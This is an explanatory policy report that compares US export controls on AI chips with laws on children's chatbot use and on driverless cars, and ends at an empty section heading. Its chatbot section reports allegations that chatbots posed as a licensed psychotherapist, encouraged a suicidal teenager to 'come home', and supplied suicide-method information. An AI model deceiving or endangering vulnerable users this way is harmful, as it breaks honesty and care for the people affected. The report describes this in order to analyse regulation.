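# Export Controls on AI Chips and Why They Differ from Rules on Chatbots and Driverless Cars

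## What are advanced AI chips, and what is an export control?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses, without a government license. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that companies use to build and run their most capable AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most export controls. BIS (2023) described the aim of the chip controls as restricting China's military modernization and its ability to violate human rights. AI policy also covers children's use of chatbots and the safety of driverless cars, but other agencies regulate those under different laws and with different tools.

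An advanced AI chip is a manufactured object that travels from a factory to a data center, a building full of networked computers. The people who benefit from its work rarely see it. A chatbot is a software service that answers typed or spoken messages. Regulators worry about its conversations, often with a child alone with a phone. With companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or another personal relationship, they also worry about the attachment the child forms. A driverless car is a vehicle on a public road. Its automated driving system, a combination of hardware and software, drives it without a human driver in defined conditions. The danger is a collision, possibly with someone who never chose to ride in the car.

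Chatbots and driverless cars run on similar hardware. The Straits Times, in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, lists chatbot assistants and autonomous vehicles among the uses of chips from Nvidia, the US company that leads the market. But a chatbot could give a thirteen-year-old dangerous advice even if the exporter held a valid license for every chip in the data center running it.

### What the chips do

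An AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with instructions for doing arithmetic with them. To train a language model, a developer has it predict each next word in an enormous body of text. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next word, calculates how much each number contributed to the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic to answer a user's message about one word at a time, without changing the numbers.

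Both jobs consist largely of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. A chip that performs thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which handles only a few. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are built this way because drawing images for video games, the original use of Nvidia's GPUs, also involves many calculations that can be done at once. Google and Amazon designed their own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs) and Trainium respectively, almost entirely for machine learning. The chips also use different software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's own platform, and a firm that has written its code for CUDA finds it hard to switch to a rival's chips, even if they are cheaper.

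Compute, short for computing power, can mean either the hardware available or the number of operations performed. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, measures hardware in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. US regulators use a related measure, total processing performance, which also accounts for the bit length of the numbers.

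The second sense explains why developers link thousands of chips together. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take a single H100 more than 3,000 years, since it performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s working together without any loss would need about four months. In practice some time is lost, because the chips divide the data and the model between them and sit idle while they wait for each other's results. The connections therefore matter almost as much as the processors, and manufacturers now sell the two together. AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, connects 72 GPUs in its Helios system, while Google's Ironwood TPUs come in pods of 9,216.

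Developers have had good reason to keep building larger clusters, because a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute grows. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, describes this finding, known as scaling laws, and estimates that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Inference needs large clusters too. A cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, whereas one that trains a model typically uses data stored on site.

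### From design to cloud customer

Companies that sell AI chips usually don't manufacture them. Nvidia, for example, designs its processors and pays others to make them. The Hindustan Times article *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reports Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia accounted for 62.5 percent of the AI computing power that the major designers shipped between April and June 2026. Google had 25.4 percent, Amazon 4.6, AMD 4.1 and China's Huawei 3.2. Other estimates of Nvidia's share are higher. The Straits Times cites industry estimates of around 80 percent for high-end data center chips, and the Hindustan Times mentions a New York Times estimate of about 90 percent for big AI projects. Much of the gap probably depends on how each estimate counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Epoch AI's figures are also imprecise. In most of its 90 percent confidence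 intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower, and it is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

Next, a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, builds up the circuits in layers on thin discs of silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals. It held a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce. South Korea's Samsung followed with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4 percent, as The Tribune reported in *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all contract-made chips, including those in phones, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips. The machines inside the foundries come from a similarly small group of suppliers.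 Heim and colleagues note that several key steps in the chain often have just one dominant firm.

An AI processor also needs fast memory beside it, or it sits idle until data arrives. That memory is usually high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Three companies hold nearly the whole market. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK hynix took 50 percent of revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's HBM market share jumps to 33%*. (The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.) Samsung's share had risen from 21 percent in just one quarter.

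Packaging joins the processor and the memory. For decades it meant little more than a protective case with electrical contacts. AI chips need an advanced form, in which the packager mounts several pieces of silicon on a shared base so that they work almost as one chip. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, with a technique it calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, and demand exceeds its supply. The Standard, in *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors*, reports that Nvidia is putting billions of dollars into extra capacity at a unit of ASE Technology, another Taiwanese company. The research firm DIGITIMES nonetheless expects TSMC to package 85.8 percent of the high-end cloud AI chips that ship in 2027, as UDN reported in *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導*. TSMC's share may be lower if the alternatives expand faster than expected.

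Server makers then fit the packaged chips onto boards and the boards into racks, with power supplies, cooling and network equipment. The largest is Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that also assembles most iPhones. Its chairman, Young Liu, said in October 2026 that it had reached its goal of building 40 percent of the world's AI servers, a company figure that Observer reported in *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers* (2026).

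Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, own most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. At the end of 2025 the four biggest owners were Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the most, because of its TPUs. Some of these firms have several roles in the supply chain. Amazon, for example, buys chips from Nvidia, designs its own, runs data centers and rents out computing power. At the end of the supply chain is the cloud customer, who uses the chips by remote access, meaning over a network and without possessing them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leases Google's TPUs in this way. A customer in one country can also rent chips located in another.

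### What an exporter has to do

A single processor may thus involve an American design, a Taiwanese foundry, Korean memory and a server plant in a fourth country. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules that list controlled items and state when a license is necessary, apply to many of the shipments between these countries. Even a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia can require a US license. The EAR cover US-origin goods anywhere in the world and anything that leaves the United States. They also cover foreign goods with more than a set share of US content and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* sets out these categories.

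Suppose an American company wants to sell servers containing Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. It first has to classify the product. The regulations give controlled goods an Export Control Classification Number, and the most relevant here are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Whether the chip belongs in the category depends on its technical performance, not on what the seller calls it.

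The company next looks at the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups and is strictest with Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It treats Macau the same way for these chips. The October 2023 rules also required a license for some countries outside that group, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains.

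The buyer's identity can also trigger a license requirement, regardless of its address. Under the same rules, an exporter had to find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent company were headquartered, so a Chinese group could not avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in a friendlier country. The exporter must also search for the buyer on the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutions and people that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Sending a listed party the items specified in its entry requires a license, even if others in the same country could buy them without one. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries making chips for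 them then needed a BIS license before delivering. A listed designer could therefore have trouble getting its own chips.

The remaining check is on how the buyer will use the product. An end-use control requires a license for particular uses, such as in certain supercomputers, and can apply to goods that would otherwise need no license. It generally takes effect when the exporter has "knowledge" of that use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking is a poor defense. Exporters carry out know-your-customer checks to learn who the customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do, and they look for red flags. Under the rules of November 2026, one red flag is a foreign data center that cannot or will not provide enough information about its own customers, and the exporter must resolve the matter before going ahead, according to *BIS Targets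 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026).

If any of these checks shows that a license is required, the company must apply to BIS for one unless it qualifies for a license exception, which is a standing permission for transactions that meet stated conditions. Some applications must include specific assurances. For example, a company that wants to send H200s to China under the January 2026 policy must certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that the recipient will screen for unauthorized remote users. A third party in the United States must also test the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

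BIS then grants the license, often with conditions, or refuses it. The likely outcome depends on the licensing policy for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the application unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there are exceptional reasons to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs the facts of each application without a presumption either way. The policy can matter more than the license requirement itself, because chips with the same classification can fall under different policies. Under the 2023 rules, an application to sell H200s to a Vietnamese company without a parent in China or another D:5 country would have had a presumption of approval, while one for a company in Shanghai would have had a presumption of denial. Since January 2026, the application for the Shanghai company can receive case-by-case review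 if the seller meets the conditions.

Some of the exporter's obligations continue after delivery. When a commenter worried that Chinese factories would resell American chipmaking equipment to military producers, BIS answered that license conditions and existing rules already required authorization for such transfers inside China.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued the first broad controls on China's access to advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them. It extended the controls to Macau in January 2023. In October 2023, it revised the definition of a controlled chip and widened the list of countries, effective November 17. On December 2, 2024, it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* recounts. The same package covered more equipment and added about 140 entries to the Entity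 List. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued additional due-diligence measures for chips and the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license for advanced chips worldwide. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. On January 15, 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The most recent rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added license requirements for several more countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also extended the controls to chips in data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

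## How are children's use of chatbots and driverless cars regulated?

An exporter of advanced AI chips often needs a license before a sale. An American company can usually release a chatbot without any agency's approval, and until recently no US statute specifically governed what a chatbot may tell a child. Families sued, and state legislatures then passed laws. Driverless cars fall in between. No federal agency approves a new car before it goes on sale, but a company needs state permits to run driverless taxis in California, and the state can narrow those permits when something goes wrong.

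### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk with chatbots that play characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year, aged 14. According to Nhando's *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (2026), Sewell spent his last months in a virtual romantic and sexual relationship with one of the chatbots, without his mother's knowledge. Garcia told senators that the chatbot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when Sewell shared suicidal thoughts, it encouraged him to "come home" to it (Fox News, *Hawley champions GUARD Act*).

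Garcia also sued Google, which had close business ties to Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go forward, including those that treated the app as a defective product. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with both companies on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design caused Sewell's death, and other families cannot rely on a verdict.

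The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods. They also allege that the system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content as he wrote them, some with more than 90 percent confidence, but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources over 100 times. The family replies that OpenAI designed those redirections to be easy to get around. Nhando describes similar claims in two other suits over the deaths of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey.

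These are allegations, and causation is hard to prove when a teenager may have been unwell before the conversations began. But lawsuits can reveal evidence that no agency was collecting. The public learned of the 377 flags from the Raines' complaint, because OpenAI had no duty to report them to a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has also started to gather such evidence. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for effects on children.

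### California's SB 243, duty by duty

California was among the first states to pass a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. Its text, *Companion chatbots* (LegiScan, 2025), places the duties on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The statute defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes customer service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a company could have trouble avoiding the law by marketing its chatbot as a homework helper.

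Two of the duties protect users of any age. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is not human. The operator must also keep a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details on its website. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Without a protocol, the operator may not let the chatbot talk to users.

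Three more duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI. It must remind the minor at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Every operator must warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

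From July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts, without identifying users. The reports will show how often chatbots gave out a hotline number, but not what happened next. In the Raine case, the more than 100 referrals that OpenAI described would have appeared in such a report only as a number.

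SB 243 relies on injured people for enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law gives no agency the power to inspect a chatbot or approve it before release. Its largest gap is probably that its protections for minors apply only when an operator "knows" the user is a minor, and an operator that never checks ages can truthfully deny knowing that a particular user is 13.

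California closed much of that gap within a year. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, contains Adam's Law, a new statute named after Adam Raine. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported it. Adam's Law replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors, and most of its requirements start in July 2027. Operators will have to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, companion chatbots will limit children to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and will send them no push notifications. For children under 16, they will also keep no memory between conversations. Only a parent will be able to change these settings.

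The new law also requires evidence that SB 243 did not. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that operators must assess the risks to children before offering a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also have child safety audits and send summaries to the state attorney general. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by January 2029. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't have to submit summaries until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost an operator up to $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over violations of certain provisions.

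Other states are writing different rules. New York's S9051B, which takes effect in January 2027, focuses on how chatbots converse with minors. Among other things, a chatbot may not present itself as human, flatter the user, or use personal or health information that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier. According to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), the law's definition covers many chatbots that were not designed or marketed as companions. A company could therefore have to follow New York's rules for a product that California's statute doesn't cover. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

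### Two bills in the Senate

Congress is considering two main proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar minors from using companion chatbots. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act with two colleagues in April 2026. It would let minors use chatbots under their parents' control.

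| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access for minors | No companion chatbots for anyone under 18 | Under 13, only through an account that a parent manages; from 13 to 17, with a parent's consent |
| Age verification | Mandatory for companion chatbots | Not mandatory |
| Suicide and self-harm | A crime to offer a chatbot that solicits minors to harm themselves | Companies refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify parents who have a linked family account |
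| Maximum penalties | Criminal fine of $250,000 per offense | As introduced: actual damages or up to $5,000 per violation in private suits, with triple damages for willful violations |
| Committee vote | Judiciary, 22–0, April 30, 2026 | Commerce, voice vote, August 5, 2026 |

Both bills changed in committee. The first draft of the GUARD Act would have required age verification for AI chatbots generally and made it a crime to offer one that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. Senators narrowed both provisions before the vote, as Newsmax reported in *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). They also dropped a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human, keeping only the disclosure at the start of each conversation. The CHATBOT Act, by contrast, became stricter. In May, Nhando objected that neither bill would make a company act when a child was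 in crisis, but the version that the committee approved in August would, according to Cruz's remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026).

The bills differ most on age checks. Parental consent and family accounts protect only children whom the company knows to be minors. A 12-year-old who enters a false birth date would lose most of the CHATBOT Act's protections, and the plaintiffs say that children got access this way. The GUARD Act would instead require companies to verify ages, so adults would have to prove theirs too.

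The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers the narrowed GUARD Act an improvement but still finds its definitions unclear and objects on privacy and free expression grounds, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026). EFF also criticizes the CHATBOT Act. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) calls it a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers use AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and legal time limits, arguing that they cut children off from useful tools and fail to address the actual harms.

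Hawley's reply is mostly moral. He told Fox News that a human who treated children as these chatbots allegedly did would be in jail, and that no amount of profit justifies the harm. Blumenthal argues that the public cannot trust the companies to follow their consciences. Neither argument addresses the privacy objection, but the amended bill partly does. It would let companies rely on information that a user has already given to a bank, an app store or the maker of a device's operating system, so they would not always have to collect a new copy of a passport. Democratic senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but still had concerns about data security. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, Cruz and Schatz argue that their bill puts parents, not technology companies, in charge. EFF objects that the government would decide how parents exercise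 that control.

The free-speech dispute could end up in court. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages, and Cruz cited the decision to support a separate bill on pornography. The Court's reasoning may not extend to chatbots, because most of what a companion chatbot writes is lawful for a minor to read.

As an alternative, ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes letting parents mark a device's user account as a child's. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block that content. Adults would not need to identify themselves. Parents would not need to know which apps their child uses, which matters in a case like Garcia's, since she thought her son was using something like a video game. But the system is voluntary for parents,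 so a child whose parents never switched it on would have no more protection than before.

By early December 2026, the full Senate had not voted on either bill. Lawmakers returned from Thanksgiving with three working weeks left, and bills that do not reach the president by the end of the year must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Some senators hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defense bill, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). Strong Senate support would not guarantee that the bills become law. The Kids Online Safety Act, a broader bill that Blumenthal also sponsors, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but was never enacted. If either chatbot bill does pass, state laws that protect children at least as well would largely remain in force.

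Australia relies more on a regulator than on lawsuits. In September 2025 its eSafety Commissioner, an independent official for online safety, registered industry codes that cover companion chatbots. Since March 2026 the codes have required services to check ages before exposing users to sexually explicit or self-harm material, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The commissioner can also demand information before anyone has proved an injury. In October 2025 she sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies, requiring them to explain how they protect children.

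### Federal rules for vehicles

Chatbot conversations are new to the law, but driverless cars fall under existing US vehicle safety law, which dates from 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale. It buys and tests some vehicles afterward, and it investigates possible defects. For example, it opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the robotaxi launched in Austin, Texas.

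Self-certification doesn't cover the most important part of a driverless car, its driving software. The federal standards mainly describe equipment, and none includes a test of how well software drives. A Jaguar that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has fitted with sensors can meet them because it still has a steering wheel and pedals.

A vehicle without those controls has more trouble complying, since some standards assume that a human driver will sit at the front. Amazon's Zoox builds such a vehicle, a small carriage whose passengers face each other. Its manufacturer can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. The manufacturer must show, among other things, that the exemption is in the public interest and, under the most relevant ground for exemption, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles on public roads in August 2025,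 but Zoox needed a broader exemption to run a paid service. Such an exemption normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, or 5,000 in total. By comparison, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026. The cap also limits how many people an unusual design can endanger before NHTSA reviews it again.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration also recently granted an exemption that lets driverless trucks stopped on a highway shoulder use warning beacons on the cab instead of the warning devices a human driver would get out and set up. Todd Spencer, the president of an association of independent truckers, called this a relaxation of safety standards for an industry that resists even minimal transparency, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

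Once driverless cars are on the road, NHTSA gets much of its evidence from the companies. A 2021 standing order requires operators of automated driving systems to report crashes. Since a 2025 amendment, they have had five days to report the most serious ones, such as those in which someone dies or goes to the hospital. They report most minor crashes monthly. NHTSA publishes the data, so outsiders can analyze it. There is no comparable national record of harmful conversations with chatbots.

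A company that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix the problem for free. For driverless cars, the fix is often new software. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. It also recalled more than 3,000 after some drove into standing water. A June 2026 recall followed more than a dozen incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway work zones. NHTSA does not normally test the new software before the cars use it, and Waymo's freeway problems returned within months.

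### State permits and the Waymo freeway ban

Federal law covers how manufacturers build vehicles, while states have traditionally decided who may drive. California extends this state authority to software that drives. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The DMV's permits also specify where the cars may go. In November 2025 the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area from parts of the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

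Waymo started freeway rides in California that same month. In May 2026 it paused them after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On November 5, three driverless Waymos entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, and a video of this spread quickly.

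On November 11, the DMV added a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit that bars the company from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The department based its finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" on repeated entries into active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV told CBS News that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

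Waymo kept its permit for city streets, where its taxis continued to run. To return to freeways, it must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV will then review the evidence. California can also take the harsher step of suspending a company's driverless permits. It did this in October 2023 to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and the DMV concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. With Waymo, the state could stop only the dangerous activity.

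According to Waymo, the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV could act anyway, because a permit authority can respond to a near miss if it finds out about it, whereas a family suing a chatbot company must show an injury. Part of the DMV's case rested on an incident that many people had watched on video, and a similar mistake on an empty road at night might have drawn less attention.

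The order applied only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

The ban came despite a strong safety record. Waymo's cars, when operating without a human driver, have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to a company figure that Potter cites. Waymo's total includes crashes in which the other driver was at fault.

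Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers set out the basic design in an earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They counted Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and divided them by the miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. For the human rate, they used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They weighted the human figures toward the places where Waymo drives most, because busy downtown streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

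Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but people often don't call the police, so the researchers also raised the human crash rate, using NHTSA's estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. This helps Waymo in the comparison but doesn't account for most of the gap. If the 82 percent figure includes this correction, removing it would still leave Waymo with about 73 percent fewer injury crashes.

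The comparison has other limits. Waymo did the analysis itself, although outsiders can check its crash counts against the federal data. Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion, at only about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads. The overall figure is also weak evidence about freeway safety. The 2025 paper excluded freeways, and Waymo's public freeway service in California began only in November 2025 and stopped for part of the following spring and summer. The 82 percent figure is therefore compatible with the DMV's order, since a car can be much safer than a human driver on city streets and still drive into a closed work zone on Route 101.

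Raw crash counts are a worse guide. Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California's dashboard listed for 2026 up to November 19, according to Land Line. That share is high mostly because Waymo drives so many of the state's driverless miles. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per mile was falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

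Britain requires evidence earlier. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorize a vehicle as self-driving before it can legally drive itself. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and lawfully without a human monitoring it. A company then takes legal responsibility for how it drives, and a person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for its driving while the system is in control. The government planned to begin smaller passenger pilots in 2026 and put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act's safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter comparison than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so even an 82 percent reduction would not by itself show whether Waymo's cars meet the British standard.

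## Why do chips call for different instruments?

The three sets of rules differ in the harm they address, the party they bind and the remedy they offer.

| | Advanced AI chips | Chatbots that children use | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | A foreign military or security service gains capability | Self-harm, sexual content, emotional dependence | Collisions |
| Who suffers it | A whole country or population | A child and the child's family | Passengers and other people on the road |
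| Whom the rules bind | Exporters, and foreign companies that resell or rent out chips | The company that offers the chatbot | The manufacturer and the operator |
| Main tools | Licenses and refusals | Lawsuits, design duties, age checks, audits | Permits, recalls, crash reports, lawsuits |
| What the tools can do after a failure | Penalize the seller | Compensate the family, force a redesign | Compensate the victim, change the software, narrow the permit |

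Some of the differences are due to historical chance. Congress wrote the vehicle safety law decades before anyone sold a ride in a driverless car. An economic theory of when a government should act before harm occurs, and when it can leave the matter to the courts, also explains much of the table, although it was developed for accidents rather than rivalry between states.

### When lawsuits are enough

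Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed the theory in the 1980s. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) compares safety regulation with liability, the duty to compensate people one has harmed. He identified four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

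Liability is attractive because a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will compare the cost of a precaution with the damages it would avoid, which is the comparison society wants it to make. No official needs to know what the precaution is. In Shavell's notation, the company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize *x + p(x)h*, where *h* is the harm an accident would do and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises. This sum is also the total cost to society.

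The match no longer holds when the company might not have to pay in full. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) replaces the second term with *p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that someone sues after the harm and *y* is what the company owns. The company then ignores harm for which nobody will sue and any harm beyond its assets.

Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, and a precaution costing $5 million a year would cut that chance to 2 percent. The precaution prevents $8 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. Whether the company buys it depends on how much the precaution reduces the company's expected liability.

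| Illustrative injurer | Chance of having to pay after causing harm | Most it can pay | Expected liability the precaution removes | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, easily traced harm | 100% | Over $100 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Large company, harm that is hard to prove | 50% | Over $100 million | $4 million | No |
| Small company, harm that is hard to prove | 50% | $20 million | $0.8 million | No |
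| Injurer beyond the reach of any court | 0% | Any amount | $0 | No |

Courts can sometimes correct for a low chance of payment by raising damages. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, recommends dividing the harm by the chance of liability. In the second row, damages of $200 million would restore the full $8 million incentive, if the company could pay them. In the third row, they would change nothing because the company still has only $20 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. In the last row, no increase in damages would help because the chance of paying is zero.

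Regulation avoids these problems, but a regulator usually can't see how much risk each company creates, so in Shavell's model it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average. The safest companies then spend too much on care and the most dangerous too little. Liability alone is therefore best when injurers are always sued and can always pay. If the chance of a suit or the ability to pay is low enough, regulation is best and liability adds nothing. In between, using both works better than using either alone. The regulator can then set a somewhat looser standard, because the threat of suits leads the riskier companies to exceed it.

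### A chatbot company, a robotaxi operator and a foreign army

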